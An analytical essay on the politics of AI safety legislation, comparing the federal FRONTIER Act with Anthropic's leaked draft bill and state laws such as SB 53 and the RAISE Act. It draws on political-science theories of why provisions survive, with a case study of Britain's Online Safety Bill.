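On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers. It would preempt state rules in much the same areas as the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), judged it much weaker in other ways. Outside evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

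The two bills also differ on what happens while the government and a company disagree about a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can order the company to stop at once, and the company then contests the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must first persuade a federal court, and the model can stay in use until the court acts. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

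Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June using export controls that gave it no hearing. But the FRONTIER Act would also address this problem by making its own process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That process gives the developer a hearing and then a court review. Anthropic could have asked for those protections without making the government wait for a court.

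Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it, according to Stanciuc in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed having evaluators work inside AI companies and giving the government power to block risky training. The proposals go well beyond the leaked draft, though they come from an essay, not a bill. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture".

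### The case for one national standard

The best argument for a federal law is that states can't do some of the regulatory work. Illinois requires outside audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define a proper audit, and the companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects the same competition for lenient audits there. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of those who approve everything. States have the same problem with safety plans. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

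National security strengthens the case for a federal role, because federal agencies have classified information about hackers and weapons that state regulators cannot see. Bullock also argues that expertise takes years to build, so the government should start before it faces an emergency. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, which had $15 million.

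The FRONTIER Act would also restore much of what companies and governors got removed from state bills. It would require yearly independent audits, which California dropped from its bill in August 2025. It would count the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike the final laws in California and New York. It would impose fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report thirty days late could cost up to $30 million. The emergency orders would let the government stop a dangerous model, a power neither state law includes. A supporter of safety rules could reasonably give up the state laws for this bill if it passed intact.

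Uniform rules have other advantages. Developers usually release a model in every state at once, so the strictest state can set the rule for people who never elected its legislature. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road". This argument would be stronger if the state laws conflicted. Bullock says the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, and a company that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day one.

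The larger problem is that the FRONTIER Act would be hard to tighten after it passes. Officials could raise its compute threshold but, according to the summary, not lower it. If developers learn to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it, because federal officials could not bring it under the act and states could not apply their own transparency or audit rules.

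A bill that replaces state laws with federal duties can lose some of those duties in the final talks and keep the preemption. Even if every duty survives, some start late. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers need not register until a year after enactment. If preemption began at once, states would lose their rules before all the federal ones applied. The drafters could prevent this by having each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

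Floor preemption would avoid most of these problems, but it would give up uniformity, and someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but from only half as many companies as federal law does. The state law is stricter for some companies but weaker overall. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be easier than comparing them as a whole.

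### What protected the state laws

State laws were easier to defend in 2025 because a senator could name people they protected. Blackburn could tell Tennessee voters that the ban threatened country singers and children. Nobody can yet name a person whom SB 53 saved from a catastrophe. But because the broad ban threatened all these laws at once, the people defending singers and children also protected the frontier AI laws.

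Two 2026 bills, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, would override state frontier AI laws but leave child safety laws alone, so groups that care mainly about children have less reason to oppose them. Bullock expects that many opponents, including child safety advocates, would support or stop opposing a bill that clearly replaced only the frontier laws. A narrower preemption clause is more reasonable, but it is also more dangerous to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because it would face less opposition.

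Governors, attorneys general and state legislators also had their own powers to defend, and they opposed the ban from both parties. The later bills offer attorneys general something in return, which under the FRONTIER Act is the option to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. State legislators would get no equivalent and would lose the power to write new rules in these areas, which may be why they organised the June letter.

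Public votes probably mattered less than the 99 to 1 count suggests. The budget provision was already in trouble when senators voted, and the defence bill attempt failed without a vote. The prospect of a recorded vote may have mattered more, because it made Blackburn choose between the compromise and the groups she had promised to protect.

Similar laws in several states also helped by giving Congress a text to copy. Bullock finds some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word in the Great American AI Act, so California's duties could continue in federal law even if Congress overrides SB 53 itself. Colorado's broader law on AI discrimination had less of this protection, and the state gave it up after one lawsuit. But matching laws are easier to override together, since one clause can cover all three.

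States can also keep some influence by using the exceptions in the federal bills. The FRONTIER Act would preserve states' rules for their own purchases, so California could refuse to buy AI systems from developers that had not passed an outside audit. A company could avoid the audit by not selling to the state, but the requirement would not depend on the state's power to regulate developers.

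## Testing the explanations of why a provision survived

California's duty to publish a safety framework survived the last weeks of the 2025 session, and by December 2026 Congress had not overridden it. It may have survived because it requires disclosure, but also because it cost companies little, because the leading developers already published frameworks, or because the governor's own experts had recommended transparency. If one of the last three reasons protected it, writing a costly new requirement as a disclosure duty will not keep that requirement from being removed.

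The table sets out five explanations and the evidence that would count against each.

| Explanation | What should survive | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Duties that cost companies little | A cheap duty falls while an expensive one stays |
| Supporters' own veto | Whatever people who can block the law insist on | A provision survives although none of its supporters could block anything |
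| Public attention | Provisions that voters hear and care about | A famous provision falls while an obscure one stays |
| Existing practice | Duties that companies already fulfil | A duty survives that few companies met before |
| Inflated demand | The milder version that sponsors wanted all along | Sponsors keep trying to restore what they lost |

A provision helps test the explanations only if they predict different results for it. For many provisions, several explanations predict the same result. California's framework duty, for example, fits at least three, so it can't show which one is right.

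The EU's duty to test and secure the most powerful models was expensive, but it survived after Parliament made binding duties a condition of the whole AI Act. That favours the veto explanation over the low-cost one. Lawmakers also delayed employers' duty to tell workers about high-risk AI, although telling them costs little. New York's ban on releasing unsafe models was probably the best-known part of the RAISE Act, but it was removed while less prominent provisions stayed. The act's sponsors returned in October 2026 with a bill to restore some of the coverage they had lost, which suggests they had wanted that coverage and had not included it just to trade it away.

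These cases rule out simple versions of the explanations, such as "cheap duties always survive". They don't completely disprove any explanation, because low cost may help a provision survive without guaranteeing it.

### When voters are not watching

Public attention is the explanation with the best-known theory behind it. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up the theory as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. The evidence came from rules on who may buy and control companies in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but which few voters follow.

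In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) argues that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are watching, which they do mainly through the media. When they aren't watching, officials tend to defer to experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned.

Culpepper compares whole issues, but the idea can be extended to clauses within one law, where it would predict that companies do best on technical wording. New York's RAISE Act fits that prediction, since legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but not the broader definition of an incident. The loss of the release ban fits less well because the ban had plenty of press coverage, though coverage in political and technology news may not have convinced the governor that many voters cared.

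A provision may also survive because one influential company wants it, even when other companies oppose it. Culpepper describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests after the financial crisis, once each worried about what the government's reforms would do to its own structure. AI developers are divided too. Anthropic supported SB 53 while technology trade groups opposed it.

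Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further, arguing that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest companies, which help to shape them. If so, a provision's survival could itself be a sign of industry influence. Dickinson draws on history and economic theory and does not test the claim on AI bills. SB 53 is some evidence against the claim because it puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, although those companies can also most easily afford to comply.

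### Designing a law to outlast its supporters

A second group of theories is about how provisions survive after they are adopted. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) starts from the problem that legislators often cannot undo an agency's departure from what they agreed.

Suppose the strictness of a rule runs from 0 to 10. The House wants 8, the Senate 6 and the president 3, and they agree on 6. The agency then enforces the rule as if they had agreed on 4. The House and Senate both want to return to 6, but the president vetoes the correction because 4 is closer to 3. Leaving aside veto overrides, as the article does, the agency can move the rule anywhere between 3 and 8 without all three agreeing to reverse it.

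The coalition therefore has to protect its bargain in advance. It can write precise instructions into the law or choose procedures that favour the people the law is meant to help. For example, it can decide who bears the burden of proof. A US drug company had to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. The coalition can also make the agency announce its plans early, so that the law's supporters can object before anything changes. Politicians can also rely on complaints from the people the law should benefit, known as "fire alarms", so that they don't have to watch the agency themselves.

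Most AI safety laws have few such alarms. If a safety framework protects someone from a cyberattack, that person will probably never know. Whistleblower protections and incident reports are partial substitutes, which is a reason to defend them even when they look minor.

Procedures do not always help the people they are meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit.

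The political scientist Terry Moe explained why the design may be poor from the start. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", he wrote in a 1989 essay quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes. Supporters usually need votes from opponents, who use that leverage to weaken the agency that will carry out the law. Supporters also expect to lose power one day, so they restrict the agency to stop their successors from redirecting it. An AI law can therefore keep its duties while its regulator lacks the money or powers to enforce them. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of 2026, for example, kept outside evaluation but let the evaluators certify themselves.

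Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows US reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after they passed. The reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests and gave new groups a reason to defend the change. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) counts Medicare as a success because older people came to see its benefits as a right. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did worse. George H. W. Bush, who was vice-president when it passed, pushed as president for new corporate tax breaks of the kind it had removed.

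For AI rules, this suggests that a disclosure duty may pass easily because it disturbs nobody, and then have no defenders when someone proposes to repeal it. An audit requirement is harder to pass but creates a business for auditors, who would lose money if it were repealed. Those auditors might also prefer lenient standards, so they would be better at defending the requirement itself than the quality of the audits. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts rarely ask whether a policy will build such support, and offer a checklist of warning signs.

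### What studies of AI lobbying have measured

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied AI companies' influence directly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewing experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions. They define regulatory capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition needs both conditions because a bad rule may have other causes and lobbying may improve a rule.

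The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most of them worried about weak rules or none, but most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in early 2024, before the main events in California and New York. The counts reflect how many experts considered a channel relevant and don't measure its effect. The interviewer had also shown the experts a table of possible channels, which may have affected their answers.

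*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses wanted laxer rules than the others did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. That fits the later resistance from France and Germany, which had young AI companies to protect. But the study did not test whether organisations got what they wanted.

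*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that companies overwhelm US regulators with technical information. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. The study therefore found little support for capture through public comments alone, though companies may not need citations in their comments if they can contact the White House directly.

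Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles published around large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can reveal tactics that never appear in a formal comment. But reporters write about lobbying when it is striking or successful, so the articles can't show how often it fails.

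All four studies help explain how companies might influence a rule, but none traces a company's request through successive drafts to a changed clause. Even a match between a request and a changed clause would not be conclusive. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, point out that a rule that suits one group does not by itself prove capture.

### Britain's Online Safety Bill

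Britain's Online Safety Bill is a hard test of the five explanations. The government removed one major provision and accepted another within seven weeks, under the same minister and with the same majority in the House of Commons. The bill covered social media, search engines and other online services, not AI developers as such, but it raised the same questions about costs, penalties and investment.

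The government introduced the bill in March 2022. It would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks from certain content that was legal but harmful to adults, such as posts promoting self-harm or eating disorders. They would also have had to state in their terms of service how they treated this content and apply those terms consistently. They could have left the content up, so this was closer to a disclosure duty than to a ban.

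Critics feared platforms would delete lawful speech to avoid penalties. Kemi Badenoch, then running for the Conservative leadership, said the bill was "legislating for hurt feelings". On 28 November 2022 the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would drop these duties. Instead, the largest platforms would have to enforce their own terms and give adults tools to filter some kinds of content. The duties to protect children stayed.

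In January, nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment to make senior managers criminally liable if their companies failed to protect children. Under the existing bill, managers could be prosecuted only for offences such as withholding information from the regulator, Ofcom. Technology trade groups opposed the change, warning that it could discourage investment. Labour supported the amendment, and the government's majority was only about 70, so the rebels had enough votes to win. Donelan conceded the day before the vote, and the rebels withdrew their amendment in return for a government version.

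| Explanation | Duties on adult content dropped | Managers' liability extended |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Poor fit, since the duties mainly required assessments and clear terms | Poor fit, since companies strongly disliked it |
| Supporters' own veto | Fits, since supporters lacked the votes to keep the duties | Fits, since rebels and Labour could defeat the government |
| Public attention | Poor fit, since the duties were famous | Fits |
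| Existing practice | Poor fit, since large platforms already had rules on much of this content | Poor fit, since managers faced no such liability |
| Inflated demand | No sign of it | Partial fit, since the rebels accepted a narrower version |

Only the veto explanation fits both changes, but in a parliament it is little more than the observation that the side with more votes won. It does not explain why so many Conservatives would defy their leaders over managers' liability when too few would do so to save the duties on adult content.

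Public attention explains part of the difference. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that online material contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of content about suicide and self-harm. The case put pressure on MPs to protect children. But the adult duties would have covered much of the same material, and they were dropped despite the attention.

Whether opponents had a respectable public reason to object may explain a provision's survival better than anything on the list. Opponents of the adult duties could say they were defending free speech, and many had no connection with the technology industry. Few MPs wanted to defend an executive who ignored a duty to protect children. This also makes the November change weaker evidence against Culpepper's theory than the table suggests. The theory predicts that business loses influence when the public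 cares, and the change was not clearly a victory for business.

Politics outside the bill also mattered. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, and the ministers who dropped the adult duties were not the ones who had introduced them. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) cites work by Moe and Michael Caldwell arguing that formal structures protect policies poorly in two-party parliamentary systems, where a new majority can easily change them. A government with a majority could have deleted the adult duties however they were drafted.

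The managers' liability survived in a weaker form. Under the act that became law in October 2023, the new offence arises only if Ofcom has first ordered a company to meet certain duties to protect children and the company has failed to obey. Managers who try to comply face little risk of prosecution. An account that ended in January, eight months before Parliament finished working on the bill, would have recorded a complete victory for the rebels.

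### Why a few cases cannot settle it

The Online Safety Bill left a long public record because it was famous and became law, but failed bills usually leave a much shorter one. Any of the bills that California's appropriations committees stopped in May 2026 may have contained disclosure duties that cost little to comply with and did not survive.

Leaving out failed bills can create a false pattern. Suppose 100 bills contain a disclosure duty, 50 contain a release ban, and 20% of each group pass. Someone who reads only the resulting laws will find 20 disclosure duties and 10 bans, and may conclude that disclosure duties survive better.

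Famous cases are also unusual because reporters and campaigners follow bills like SB 1047 closely. These cases probably make public attention and heavy company lobbying look more common than they are. A quiet cut to an obscure bill might have met no opposition.

Lobbying is partly hidden, and the visible part can mislead. Researchers can read a company's letter to a committee but can't hear a phone call to the governor, so they may credit the letter for a change that the call may have caused. Private promises are even harder to find. If a sponsor agreed in June to drop a clause but didn't announce it until September, a press campaign in August will look like the cause.

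The features also tend to occur together. Disclosure duties, for example, are often cheap, familiar to companies and easy to define. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible combinations, but this subject has only about a dozen well-documented rules. Those rules are not independent, either. New York's governor copied most of her text from California's, so a duty that survived in both states does not count as two separate confirmations.

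### Evidence that would do better

Lewis ran a stronger test. Political scientists had argued that US agencies last longer if Congress shields them from the president, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms. But the politics around an agency might be what protects it, and its design might merely reflect those politics. Lewis collected data on 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 250 of which had ended by the end of that period. Lewis then compared agencies with different designs, accounting for the kind of work they did and whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when they began.

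Several design features still made a difference. Lewis estimates that agencies created by statute lasted about 1.6 times as long as those created by executive action, other things being equal. Agencies that had to include members of both parties lasted about three times as long as those without that rule. The evidence that fixed terms helped was weaker. Agencies run by commissions lasted about half as long as others once Lewis accounted for the other features, even though a commission sounds like a safeguard. A researcher who studied only a few well-known commissions could easily have missed this.

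Even this study could not measure how strongly outside groups supported each agency, so that support may explain some of the apparent effect of design.

A similar study of AI rules would follow individual clauses through every published version of many bills, including those that failed. For each clause, researchers would record its likely cost, how many companies it covered, whether they already complied, who supported it and whether those supporters could block the bill. They would also record how much news coverage the clause received before the decision, because a dramatic cut attracts coverage afterwards. The people coding these features should not know which clauses survived. The data should also include party control, because Patashnik and Zelizer cite research finding that US laws passed under unified government are more likely to keep their original form.

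Nobody knows how long duties still in force will last. SB 53's duties, for example, took effect in January 2026, so by December they had lasted at least eleven months. Lewis handled the same problem with agencies by using a standard statistical method, which counts an agency that still exists as having lasted at least until the last date checked.

The four-column documents from EU trilogues already contain some of the data needed for these tests. Researchers could use them to check how often the final wording followed Parliament, the Council or the Commission across hundreds of laws, most of them unrelated to AI.

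To test whether public attention protects safety clauses, researchers need an event that changes attention without changing the bill. An earthquake or a royal funeral, for example, can push a bill out of the news in the week of a decision. If legislators cut more safety clauses in such weeks than in ordinary ones, attention probably protects those clauses. Researchers would need to compare many decisions, and several hundred might be enough.

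Negotiators' private limits would still be the hardest thing to record. Researchers could interview sponsors before the closing talks, ask which clauses they would give up, and promise to keep the answers sealed until the bill passed or failed. Such interviews would have shown whether California's sponsors expected to keep the audits. Neither the drafts nor the sponsors' later statements can establish that.
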